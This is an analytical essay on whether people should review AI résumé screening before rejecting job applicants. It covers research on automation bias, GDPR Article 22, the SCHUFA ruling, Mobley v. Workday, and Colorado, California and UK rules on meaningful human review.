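The argument for human-only rejection assumes that a rejection matters to the candidate, that the employer is unlikely to discover a mistaken rejection because it never sees rejected candidates at work, and that a person who opens the application can notice an error and be held responsible for it. If all three are true, a person should check the application before the candidate is rejected.

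One objection to the first premise is that 360 people will be rejected whatever method the hospital uses, and most of them can apply elsewhere. A refusal within the hour may also be kinder than a month of silence. The objection is fair for a single rejection, but weaker when many employers use the same screener. If ten employers each wrongly reject a qualified applicant 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is one in ten billion. If all ten use one system with that error rate, and it judges her the same way each time, the chance is one in ten. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues call this effect "outcome homogenization" in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022). Real employers fall somewhere in between, because they configure their systems differently. Human recruiters' errors aren't fully independent either, since recruiters can share prejudices.

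The second premise describes what statisticians call the selective labels problem. The hospital finds out within months if it has hired a bad clerk, but it never finds out that it turned away an excellent one. Even if every clerk it hires does well, its screener could be rejecting good applicants for years without the hospital noticing.

But human rejections are just as invisible, so it isn't obvious why this premise favours people. A recruiter who turns away the applicant who would have been the best clerk never finds out. The software's misreadings are easier to catch, because anyone who opens the file can see what it missed. The premise therefore supports having a person check what the software extracted, but gives much less support to the idea that people are better at predicting who will do the job well. To test its predictions, the hospital could give four of its 40 interview places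 to randomly chosen eligible applicants from lower in the ranking and see how they do.

The third premise is the most disputed because human screeners discriminate, so an employer can't assume that sending a decision to a person makes it fairer. A 2017 review of American field experiments by Lincoln Quillian and colleagues found that white applicants received on average 36% more callbacks than equally qualified Black applicants, and that the gap had not shrunk since 1989. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters later sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 of the largest American companies and reported in 2022 that distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. These experiments recorded employers' responses but not who made the decisions, so software may have made some of the later rejections. Still, the newest models that Vohra and Ravikiran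 tested showed a gap of only 0.2 points, though on just 12 base profiles.

### When algorithms choose better

Some field evidence suggests that algorithms can also pick better candidates. In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, Bo Cowgill describes training an algorithm on a company's past hiring decisions for white-collar jobs. Applicants the algorithm favoured were randomly assigned to either a guaranteed interview or the usual human screening. The algorithm's candidates were 14% more likely to pass the interviews and receive an offer, 18% more likely to accept one, and more productive once hired. The gains came mainly from unusual candidates, such as those without a referral or a degree from an elite college, whom human screeners had judged inconsistently.

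Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman compared two kinds of algorithm in *Hiring as Exploration* (2020), using past applications for professional jobs at a large American firm. A conventional algorithm, which favours applicants who resemble successful past candidates, selected people who were more likely to be hired than those the firm had chosen, but far fewer of them were Black or Hispanic. The second algorithm gave extra credit to applicants the firm knew little about, to learn from them. It improved on the firm's hiring rate and selected a more diverse group.

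A third study, *Discretion in Hiring* (Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li, 2018), examined 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendations ended up with workers who left sooner. This suggests that many of those managers overrode the test because they were biased or mistaken, not because they knew something it had missed.

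These results seriously challenge any claim that people choose better, but they are weaker evidence about automatic rejection. Cowgill's random comparison covered applicants the algorithm recommended for interviews, so it tested automatic invitations. Li, Raymond and Bergman used historical data and had to estimate how applicants the firm never interviewed would have done. All three studies used tools built from data on earlier applicants or workers, but a language model that labels résumés against written criteria may have learned nothing about who succeeds at the job.

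The control also allows the hospital to use a good algorithm to order the queue. Its recruiters can follow that order closely, as long as they open every application. *Voice AI in Firms* (Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment with a similar division of work at the interview stage. About 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs had an interview with either a recruiter or an AI voice agent, and human recruiters made the decision in both cases. The AI interviews led to 12% more job offers and 17% better retention after a month.

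The control still has drawbacks. If recruiters override a good ranking for bad reasons, the hospital will interview weaker candidates than those the algorithm ranked highest. Recruiters may also follow a bad ranking out of automation bias, in which case the hospital will have paid for a review that doesn't catch the errors.

The last part of the third premise is that a person can answer for the error. A recruiter who decided on an application can give a reason, and the applicant can dispute it. An employer can also answer for its software, and legally it often has to, but without such a recruiter it can blame the vendor's product, and the vendor can blame the employer's settings. The argument for human-only rejection therefore gives stronger support for having someone check for misreadings and answer for them than for the claim that people will find better clerks.

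### European law on decisions made solely by machine

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example.

The right doesn't apply if the automated decision is necessary for entering into a contract, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. Consent is doubtful in hiring, since an applicant who needs the job can hardly refuse. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the employer must still let the applicant ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Human-only rejection is stricter because a person must make the decision before the applicant is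 rejected. This matters because few applicants will contest a decision if they don't know that a machine made it.

Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, the contract exception may cover a business that receives tens of thousands of applications and can't practically sift them by hand. A hospital with 400 applications and two recruiters would struggle to claim the exception on that basis. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording the article so that the exception could apply even where a person could have made the decision. In a 2025 act, the UK replaced its version with rules that permit most automated decisions as long as the organisation provides similar safeguards.

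Companies could easily avoid Article 22 if "solely" excluded every case in which a person sends the final letter. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this in a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave the bank a poor score for her. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and it gave only a general explanation, citing trade secrecy. SCHUFA argued that it merely prepared information and that the bank made the decision.

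The court disagreed and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the third party that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, an insufficient score led to refusal in almost every case. The judges reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap, because the rules wouldn't apply to the agency, which didn't make the decision, and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

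The ruling concerns loans, so applying it to hiring is an inference, though a natural one. If the hospital bought scores from a vendor and its recruiters almost never interviewed anyone who scored below 70, the score would have much the same role as SCHUFA's. Even if a recruiter signed the refusals, whether the ruling applied would depend on how often she departed from the score, and why.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

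In an American lawsuit that may help define how courts handle AI screening, Workday makes an argument much like SCHUFA's. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* (2026) calls it the first case to broadly challenge the algorithms behind such software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform starting in 2017 and that every employer rejected him.

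*Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), the order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that let the case go ahead, describes two of Mobley's applications. He was working for Hewlett Packard on contract when he applied for a job there whose listed qualifications allegedly matched those for the role he already had. He received a rejection the next month. He also applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later.

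Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the complaint in January 2024. In July, she dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and the theory that Workday is an employment agency. But she allowed the adverse-impact claims to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated rejecting candidates to it. Workday had argued that it only supplied a tool that applied its customers' criteria. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the judge answered that the software was allegedly "recommending some candidates to move forward and rejecting others". Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* also quotes her as writing that a distinction between human and software decision-makers could "potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era".

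At that stage a judge has to accept the plaintiff's allegations as true, so none of this is a finding about what the software did. A rejection before two in the morning suggests nobody read the application, but it doesn't show which program rejected it. A fixed rule the employer set up could act as fast as an AI model. According to ITPro's *'The claims in the suit are false'*, another plaintiff, Jill Hughes, says some employers told her she didn't meet a minimum requirement that she did meet. Either a faulty rule or a misread résumé could have caused that.

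In May 2025, the judge provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to opt in to the age claim as a collective. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* quotes their shared grievance as the use of Workday's AI to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants", which covers much more than automatic rejections. In July 2025, the judge extended the collective to people screened with HiredScore, which Workday had acquired. She postponed ruling on Workday's objection that HiredScore used different algorithms, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

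The court made several further rulings in 2026:

- In May, a magistrate judge refused to give the plaintiffs Workday's bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, explain that attorney-client privilege protected it because Workday's lawyers had curated it.
- In June, Judge Lin let claims under California law proceed. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (2026), she held that an agent is directly liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable. She also allowed a disability claim alleging that the tools can infer poor health from signs such as medical leave, but she dismissed a new claim of bias against Asian Americans.
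- By early July, the court had refused to let Workday appeal mid-case on whether federal age discrimination law allows an adverse-impact claim here, as Mealey's' *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026) reports.
- On 7 October, an order confirmed that more than 15,000 people had joined the age collective, according to a Forbes report cited in Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026).

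The May ruling matters to employers as well as the plaintiffs. Workday says it rigorously tests its products for bias, but an outsider can't check that claim against data the company keeps privileged. This gives the hospital more reason to run its own tests on the configured system.

In September, the four named plaintiffs asked the court to certify nationwide classes for claims of race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Maatman, Brown and Underwood say in *The Class Action Weekly Wire* that the proposed class includes applicants whom the tools ranked, scored or shortlisted as well as those they rejected. The plaintiffs mainly argue that Workday used the same screening design for all its customers, so a court can decide once for everyone whether it produced a disparity.

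Workday replied on 10 November with two filings, one opposing the classes and one asking the judge to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both. Of the three disputed features, one compares a résumé with the job posting, one measures how well an application fits the vacancy, and one suggests past applicants to recruiters. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that each customer switches on and configures the features, and that recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to reject. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people in the collective.

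Part of this argument is sound, because whether the software rejected anyone depends on what each customer did with its output. The same score can decide the outcome at an employer where nobody opens the low-scoring applications and only set the reading order at one where recruiters open them all. This supports Workday's view that a court would have to look job by job, but it also means Workday can't know that its customers made every decision unless it knows which applications they opened.

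Workday also argues, less convincingly, that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and the nearly 500 that hadn't. Most job applications end that way. If one group of employers turned down 98% of older applicants and the other 94%, a plaintiff with a few hundred applications might describe both groups the same way. Only a comparison of rates could show whether the feature made a difference. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age because the data contained no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation, so the plaintiffs may not have that evidence either.

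The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Infobae reported that, as of 12 November, she hadn't ruled on whether to break up the collective. No court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

A win for Workday wouldn't protect its customers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted in 2024 that employers can't escape liability by delegating a traditional function such as hiring. If Workday convinces the court that its customers make the decisions, rejected applicants have a reason to sue those customers instead. A hospital sued this way would have to show who decided on each application, which it couldn't do for those nobody had opened.

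### The University of Michigan's rule

Some employers already have a similar control in their policies. *Resume Screening*, the University of Michigan's guidance for its hiring managers and HR staff, makes AI output advisory only and "never" the basis for eliminating or selecting candidates. Staff may use approved tools to summarise résumés, show how an applicant's experience relates to the required qualifications, and flag gaps or questions for follow-up. They must check the summaries against the original application and document a human rationale for each screening and selection decision.

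This is stricter than the control in one respect, because it also covers decisions to advance applicants. A hospital that followed it couldn't automatically invite the 25 applicants with the best labels, even if its recruiters then read the other 375.

The guidance is less clear about applications that nobody opens. Suppose a manager at the university asks an AI tool to rank 400 applications by fit, reads the first 100, and writes a sound reason for each decision. She might believe she has followed the rule, since the tool eliminated no one and she made every decision herself. But if rejection is defined by its effect, she used the tool's ranking to eliminate the 300 people whose applications she didn't read. The university could prevent this by requiring a documented human reason for every applicant who doesn't advance.

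## When human review changes the outcome

A recruiter could open all 400 applications, write a reason beside each decision and still do exactly what the software recommended every time. The hospital would meet the second control as worded, but its applicants would have gained only a signature. For a review to change outcomes, four conditions have to hold:

- The reviewer sees the evidence, which means the application itself as well as the label or score.
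- She has time to read it.
- She has the authority to disagree with the software, without asking permission or suffering for it in her appraisal.
- Over many applications, she sometimes does disagree.

The hospital can give recruiters evidence, time and authority before screening starts, but it can learn only from the results whether they disagree with the system. If its tests found that the system gets 3% of applications wrong, the system should make about 12 errors in 400 applications, so a recruiter who changes nothing has almost certainly missed some. Changing nothing in a batch of ten is much weaker evidence of missed errors, because the system has a 74% chance of making no errors in ten applications.

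Reviewing 400 applications takes 20 hours at three minutes each, or ten hours for each of the hospital's two recruiters, but only 67 minutes in total at ten seconds each. In ten seconds a recruiter can read a label and click, but she can't check the second page of a résumé for payroll software. The hospital has to log the time for each application separately, because a recruiter who spends 12 minutes on each of 100 applications and skips the other 300 also averages three minutes. Even then, the log doesn't show whether she read a file or just left it open.

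Employers have rarely asked recruiters to show how they decided on a candidate. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, writes that he can't remember anyone asking for this in his 20 years in recruiting, although employers did track how fast recruiters worked.

### What people do with a biased recommendation

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when a recruiter declines an applicant because the software wrongly marked a criterion "absent". In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the software didn't flag it, as when a recruiter doesn't notice that a payroll job was just two weeks of work experience.

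Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether people would correct a racially biased screener. They recruited American adults online and analysed 1,526 screening rounds by 528 of them. In each round, a participant read a job description and five résumés and had four minutes to choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. All four were men whose names and memberships signalled their race, and other volunteers had already rated their work histories as about equally good. The fifth candidate's work history was in a different occupation. Anyone who avoided him had to choose two candidates from one racial group and one from the other.

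Every participant first did a round without AI, then three more in random order with simulated AI recommendations that were balanced, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers based the moderate bias on the rates at which three real embedding models had favoured white candidates, or on the reverse of those rates. In the severe rounds, the AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

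The table shows the estimated probability that a participant chose two white candidates and one non-white candidate. The higher-status jobs included nurse practitioner and construction manager, and the lower-status ones included housekeeper and food preparer.

| Simulated recommendation | Higher-status jobs | Lower-status jobs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favours white candidates | 75% | 70% |
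| Moderately favours non-white candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Only non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

Participants showed no significant preference for either group when they received no recommendations or balanced ones. When the simulated AI was moderately biased, it favoured white candidates about 74% of the time for higher-status jobs and 77% for lower-status ones, and participants favoured them at nearly the same rate. Participants resisted severe bias somewhat, but still chose the favoured group about 90% of the time for higher-status jobs.

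The recommendations influenced even people who rated them as poor. For higher-status jobs, these people were 44.6% less likely to prefer white candidates when the AI recommended only non-white candidates than when there was no AI. A recruiter saying that she ignores the score is therefore weak evidence that she does.

Half of the participants took an implicit association test before screening, and the others took it afterwards. The test measures unconscious associations by timing how quickly people sort words or pictures into paired categories, here race and social status. Taking it first seemed to make participants about 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job. For higher-status jobs, preference rose by 13.0% for Black candidates and 12.7% for Hispanic candidates. For lower-status jobs, preference for Asian candidates fell by 12.6%.

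Overall, the test's timing had a significant effect that depended on the job's status, but none of the individual comparisons was significant. Participants' test scores didn't help predict their choices, so any benefit may have come from being reminded to think about race. A hospital could reasonably try such a reminder, but it shouldn't rely on one to correct a biased screener.

The experiment probably overstates how readily a recruiter would follow bad advice. The four main candidates were about equally qualified, so participants lost nothing by using the recommendation to choose among them. The experiment doesn't show how often people would reject a clearly better candidate on a software recommendation. The participants also had no job at stake and no colleague who would have to work with the person they chose. In about 15% of the original rounds, they picked the candidate with the wrong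 work history, which suggests that some weren't reading closely. Wilson and colleagues excluded those rounds, along with others affected by an error in the recommendations.

But near-equal candidates are common at the cut-off, and real recruiters often have no more time than the participants, who had four minutes for five résumés, or 48 seconds each. Prior hiring experience didn't measurably protect participants, but few had much of it, so we can't tell from the experiment how professionals would behave.

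### When the reviewers are professionals

For his 2022 working paper, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés, and randomly varied whether they received AI recommendations and how accurate these were. Recruiters with the better AI made less accurate assessments than those with the worse one, spent less time on the résumés, and were more likely to accept the recommended candidate automatically. Recruiters with the worse AI stayed more attentive and learned when to depart from its advice. More experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect.

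This complicates the usual hope that review will matter less as software improves. If the software makes *E* errors and a reviewer catches a share *c* of them, the number left is:

$$\text{errors left} = E(1-c)$$

Suppose the hospital's software makes 40 errors in 400 applications and recruiters catch 60% of them, which leaves 16. A new version makes only 20 errors, but the recruiters trust it more, check it less carefully and catch only 15%, which leaves 17, one more than before the upgrade. These catch rates are invented, and one working paper can't establish that better AI generally makes hiring worse. If the recruiters had caught 30% of the new version's errors, only 14 would have remained. The hospital therefore has to test its recruiters and software together, and repeat the test when it upgrades the software.

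The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment on discrimination, in which Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues asked 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. Some received advice from a system that discriminated by gender, and others from one programmed to be fair. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory advice as the fair advice, so their oversight didn't prevent discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system were less biased, though participants' own prejudices still affected them.

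In follow-up interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation. Recruiters can make little use of their authority to disagree if they don't know what would justify disagreeing. The hospital can tell them to override the label whenever the application contradicts it, and to refer the case to a colleague if the criterion itself seems wrong.

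Experts in other fields also follow incorrect AI suggestions, a tendency known as automation bias. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced readers classified 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell further among the least experienced, from 80% to 20%.

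Live hiring is harder to study because an employer seldom knows which applicants its software misjudged. No published field study from 2026 seems to have measured how often recruiters catch a screener's mistakes. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by Resume Builder, a company that sells résumé tools, in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. Even if that figure is accurate, it doesn't show how long reviewers at the other companies spent or whether they ever disagreed with the software. Staney reports a late-2026 JobAssist survey of nearly 5,000 workers. Among those who used several AI systems, 59% said that managing them had become a meaningful part of their job, but only 24% said this work appeared in their job description or performance goals. The survey wasn't limited to recruiters, but it suggests that employers may be relying on reviews they have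 set aside no time for.

### Whether oversight rules make bad systems look safe

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), technology policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that called for human oversight and argued that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. He argued that requiring oversight also causes harm, because it makes a faulty system seem safe enough to use and shifts blame from those who chose it to those who operate it. Green proposed that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all, produce evidence that its form of oversight works, and submit both to public review.

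Suppose a hospital's managers know that the screener often misreads part-time work but approve it because "a recruiter checks everything". If the recruiter has ten seconds per application, she will miss most of the misreadings. When an applicant complains, the record will show the recruiter's name on the rejection but nothing about the managers who set her workload. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

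Other researchers reply that poor oversight results from poor conditions, which an organisation can change. Sarah Sterz and colleagues argued in 2024 that a person can oversee a system effectively if she has enough power to affect what happens, access to the relevant information, control over her own attention and conduct, and suitable intentions. A recruiter who has ten seconds to decide and can't see the résumé lacks most of these, so her failure doesn't show that human review can't work.

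The reply is persuasive, but it doesn't show that a given employer has created those conditions, or that creating them would be enough. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could reject the advice but still followed it. Green's demand for evidence in advance is compatible with good design, and it makes the organisation that wants to use the software responsible for supplying that evidence. The second control gives the hospital no reason to approve a screener that it would consider too inaccurate or biased to use without a recruiter's review.

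### Judging first, or never seeing the score

Having reviewers commit to a judgment before they see the machine's can reduce automation bias. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and other designs in a 2021 experiment in which 199 people used an AI's advice to choose healthier ingredients for meals. Designs that made people think before accepting the advice reduced their reliance on wrong answers more than explanations alone did. But participants liked these designs less, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most.

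In a 2022 experiment by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool, and some had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice. Those who did were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. Recording an answer first may therefore help people reject an AI's mistakes, but also make them less willing to accept its correct advice.

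Neither experiment involved recruiters, and the hospital would have to spend extra time on every application. It could reduce that time by asking only about the required criteria. The recruiter would see the source lines and the full résumé, record "present", "absent" or "unclear" for each criterion, and only then see the system's labels. If the two disagreed, she would look again and keep both findings on record. The software's choice of source lines would still influence her, so she would also need to see the lines it hadn't used.

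A further step is to hide the machine's scores altogether. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, participants who saw no recommendations treated the groups about equally, so hiding biased recommendations would presumably have helped. But the round without recommendations always came first, and these participants had no measurable bias of their own, whereas a real recruiter might. Hiding the recommendations would also remove any useful information in them, and the Joint Research Centre's experiment suggests that fair advice can reduce discrimination.

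It seems sensible to hide an overall score, because a recruiter can't check it, and only to delay the criterion labels, since she can check those. Hiding the score achieves little if the software still sorts the applications by it. A recruiter who opens them in that order may guess that the later ones scored lower, and she will also be more tired when she reaches them. Shuffling the applications would prevent this.

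### Planted errors and limits on speed

Airport security staff search for weapons that almost never appear, and people are bad at finding rare things. In a 2005 laboratory study by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, people who searched images for tools missed about 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Some airports deal with this by inserting fake weapons into X-ray images to test their staff and keep them alert.

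A recruiter using an accurate screener has the same problem, because most of the labels she checks will be right. The hospital could add invented applications with known labelling errors to each batch and count how many of the errors she catches. In a 2008 experiment with 24 people managing faults in a simulated industrial system, Elin Bahner and colleagues found that exposing operators to automation failures during training made them check a decision aid more thoroughly, though still not completely. There seems to be no published test of planted errors in résumé screening, so it is unknown whether they would improve recruiters' attention or only measure it.

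It takes many planted errors to measure a recruiter's catch rate reliably. If the hospital plants ten errors and a recruiter catches three, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. If she catches all ten, she could still miss up to about 26% in the long run. The hospital would have to combine results from several vacancies, and vary the errors so that recruiters don't learn to recognise the invented applicants. It should never plant a false label on a real application, because a recruiter who missed it would wrongly reject a real person.

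Reading quotas, which limit how many applications a recruiter may decide in an hour, are the measure with the least evidence. A quota of 20, for example, allows three minutes for each application. American federal rules similarly limit laboratory workers who screen cell samples for cancer to 100 slides in 24 hours. More time can help. In a 2022 paper, Charvi Rastogi and colleagues found that people relied less on an AI's initial suggestion when they had longer to decide. But that experiment involved predicting students' grades, and no known study has tested a quota on recruiters.

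A limit on review speed is worth having because it stops a manager from demanding 400 decisions in a morning, but it can't make anyone read carefully. It shouldn't apply rigidly to each application, since a recruiter may need 30 seconds for an applicant who has never worked in an office and ten minutes for one with a career in three countries. A quota for disagreements would be worse than none, because a recruiter who had to overturn 5% of labels would overturn some correct ones to meet it.

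### Colorado's presumption

Lawmakers and regulators have started to define what a real review requires. The most detailed American example is Colorado's SB 26-189, which applies to technology that "materially influences" a decision about a job. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) explains that the act has no general exemption for human review. An employer is covered if the tool's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, even if a person makes the final decision. The act excludes tools that only summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information.

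The Colorado Department of Law adopted rules under the act on 19 November 2026. According to Staney, who quotes the adopted text, an output is "presumed to Materially Influence" a decision if it ranks, scores, classifies or recommends a person and the employer reviews it before or while making the decision. The criterion labels in the hospital's system classify applicants, so a recruiter who sees one would probably trigger the presumption.

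An employer can rebut it with evidence about the person who decided, including evidence that she:

- independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the AI's output;
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so;
- had the authority to conduct her own review;
- had the expertise to judge the subject.

The employer can also point to a decision that went against the output. The Colorado list therefore closely matches the four conditions for a review that can change the outcome, and also includes expertise.

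In the rules' hiring example, a manager reviews work samples, interviews each candidate and sees their AI scores. The presumption still applies because she saw the scores while deciding, but she can probably rebut it if she has evidence of her review. She can't rebut it if she hires the top person on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) describes a narrower October draft, in which the presumption applied if the decision-maker saw the output and her decision matched it. In the adopted version, the presumption can arise even if they don't match, though the mismatch is evidence for the employer. This seems fairer to applicants, because a score can influence a manager even when she departs from it. For instance, she might interview someone with a score of 60 but never consider anyone below 50.

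However, if disagreements count as evidence that reviews are real, an employer might encourage recruiters to overturn a few labels for show. An honest recruiter who agrees with an accurate system could also look worse than a careless one who disagrees at random. A disagreement is better evidence if the application supports it, and the hospital can show that only if the recruiter recorded which passage changed her mind.

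Business groups thought the October draft already went too far. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked the department to narrow the presumption to match the statute. He also asked for at least 12 months to comply after the final rules appear, because the department had promised only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" without defining them. The complaint about timing has merit, since employers have only a few weeks between adoption and the effective date. The case for a narrower presumption is weaker if recruiters behave at all like the participants in these experiments, who moved most of their decisions towards the AI's recommendations.

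The presumption gives employers a reason to hide scores from recruiters, but hiding them may not take the software outside the act. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) lists filtering or narrowing the information a decision-maker considers as another way an output can have material influence. If the hospital hides the labels but uses them to choose which applications its recruiters open first, it probably still has to comply. This reading is in some tension with the act's exclusion for tools that only organise or route information, and employers will have to wait for a court or the attorney general to resolve it.

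### What an applicant gets in Colorado

If the rebuttal succeeds, the act doesn't apply to that use of the tool. This doesn't show that the employer treated applicants fairly, and it is no defence to a discrimination claim under another law. The hospital's simplest course would be to assume that the act covers its screener and send the required notices, which would add a paragraph to each rejection letter. Otherwise it might have to defend its recruiters' reasoning for 360 separate rejections.

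Covered employers must tell applicants about the tool before using it and, within 30 days of a rejection, explain the decision and the tool's part in it. The first draft of the rules, in the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would also have required the notice to describe the role of any human reviewer. In one of its examples, an employer tells an unsuccessful candidate that it gave an automated score the same weight as its interviewers' scores. To write such a sentence truthfully, a hospital would first need to find out how much weight its recruiters gave the labels.

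A rejected applicant can also ask for a human review of the decision. According to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, a meaningful review requires a reviewer whom the employer has designated and trained, and who has real authority to change the decision, considers the available primary evidence and doesn't simply defer to the output. The reviewer also needs to know the tool's purpose, limitations, inputs and main factors. Under the adopted rules, Staney writes, the employer has ten days to confirm the request and 45 days to finish the review, and AI "may not assist" with it.

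If 36 of the hospital's 360 rejected applicants asked for a review and each review took 20 minutes, the reviews would take 12 hours. The employer can refuse a review that isn't commercially reasonable. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the factors include the possible harm to the person, the cost, technical feasibility and the availability of qualified staff, and that a company that refuses needs specific evidence. A hospital that had saved more than 12 hours of work by using the software would have weak grounds for refusing because of the time involved.

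Timing is the larger problem for applicants. If an applicant is notified on day 30 and requests a review immediately, a 45-day review ends on day 75, when the hospital will probably have already hired its clerk. The reviewer might decide that the applicant should have had an interview, but there would be no interviews left to give. The main advantage of human-only rejection over a right to appeal is that a person reads the application before the rejection, when a careful reading can help the applicant more.

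The rules were not yet final in early December. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) lists the remaining steps as a formal opinion from the attorney general, filing with the secretary of state, and a 20-day wait after publication. Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging the act in federal court and has 28 days from the rules' adoption to ask the judge to block it. Under a court order, the attorney general can't enforce the act until 14 days after the judge rules on that motion. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, usually after giving the employer 60 days to correct the violation.

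### California and the UK

Unlike Colorado's act, California's privacy regulations don't cover a tool if the reviewer knows how to interpret its output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision.

| Condition | Rebutting Colorado's presumption | Colorado's review after a rejection | Staying outside California's privacy regulations |
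| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence | Independent review of substantial information other than the output | Considers the available primary evidence | Analyses the output with other relevant information |
| Time | The time reasonably necessary | Not listed | Not listed |
| Authority | Authority to conduct her own review | Authority to approve, change or override the decision | Authority to make or change the decision |
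| Disagreement | A decision against the output counts as evidence | Must not simply defer to the output | Not listed |

The tests in the second and third columns follow the summary by Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, which mentions no minimum review time for either. This is a serious gap because even a recruiter with full authority and every document can't make use of them in ten seconds. An employer would, however, struggle to argue that she had analysed anything in that time.

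California's SB 947 covers discipline and dismissal but not hiring. An applicant rejected by the hospital would have no right to a review under it, although a payroll clerk facing dismissal might.

The UK's 2025 data protection reform treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means using software to evaluate personal characteristics such as someone's performance at work. The act doesn't define "meaningful" any further. In earlier guidance, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's privacy regulator, said reviewers should weigh the recommendation against the other available information, have the authority and competence to go against it, and not apply it routinely.

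Under that test, a British hospital whose recruiter spent ten seconds confirming each of 360 rejections would probably be making solely automated decisions, even if a person's name appeared on the letters. The hospital would then have to tell applicants about the decisions and provide the other safeguards for automated decisions. If the recruiter spent three minutes on each application and sometimes disagreed with the labels, the hospital would have a much stronger case that a person had decided.

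## Overrides, exceptions and the audit record

A recruiter who sometimes disagrees with the labels can prove it later only if the hospital recorded each disagreement when it happened. The fourth control requires such a record for every override, but "override" covers several acts. A count of overrides alone can't show whether the software misread résumés, the criteria were too strict or a recruiter had favourites.

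### Four kinds of override

| Kind | Payroll example | What changes in the record | What many of them would suggest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correcting a misread fact | The label for payroll software is "absent", but page two of the résumé names Sage | The label, with the line that the software missed | The software reads badly |
| Judging the same evidence differently | The system labels "worked out stoppages from wages" as "unclear", and the recruiter takes it to mean calculating deductions | The label, with both findings kept | The statement of evidence is vague |
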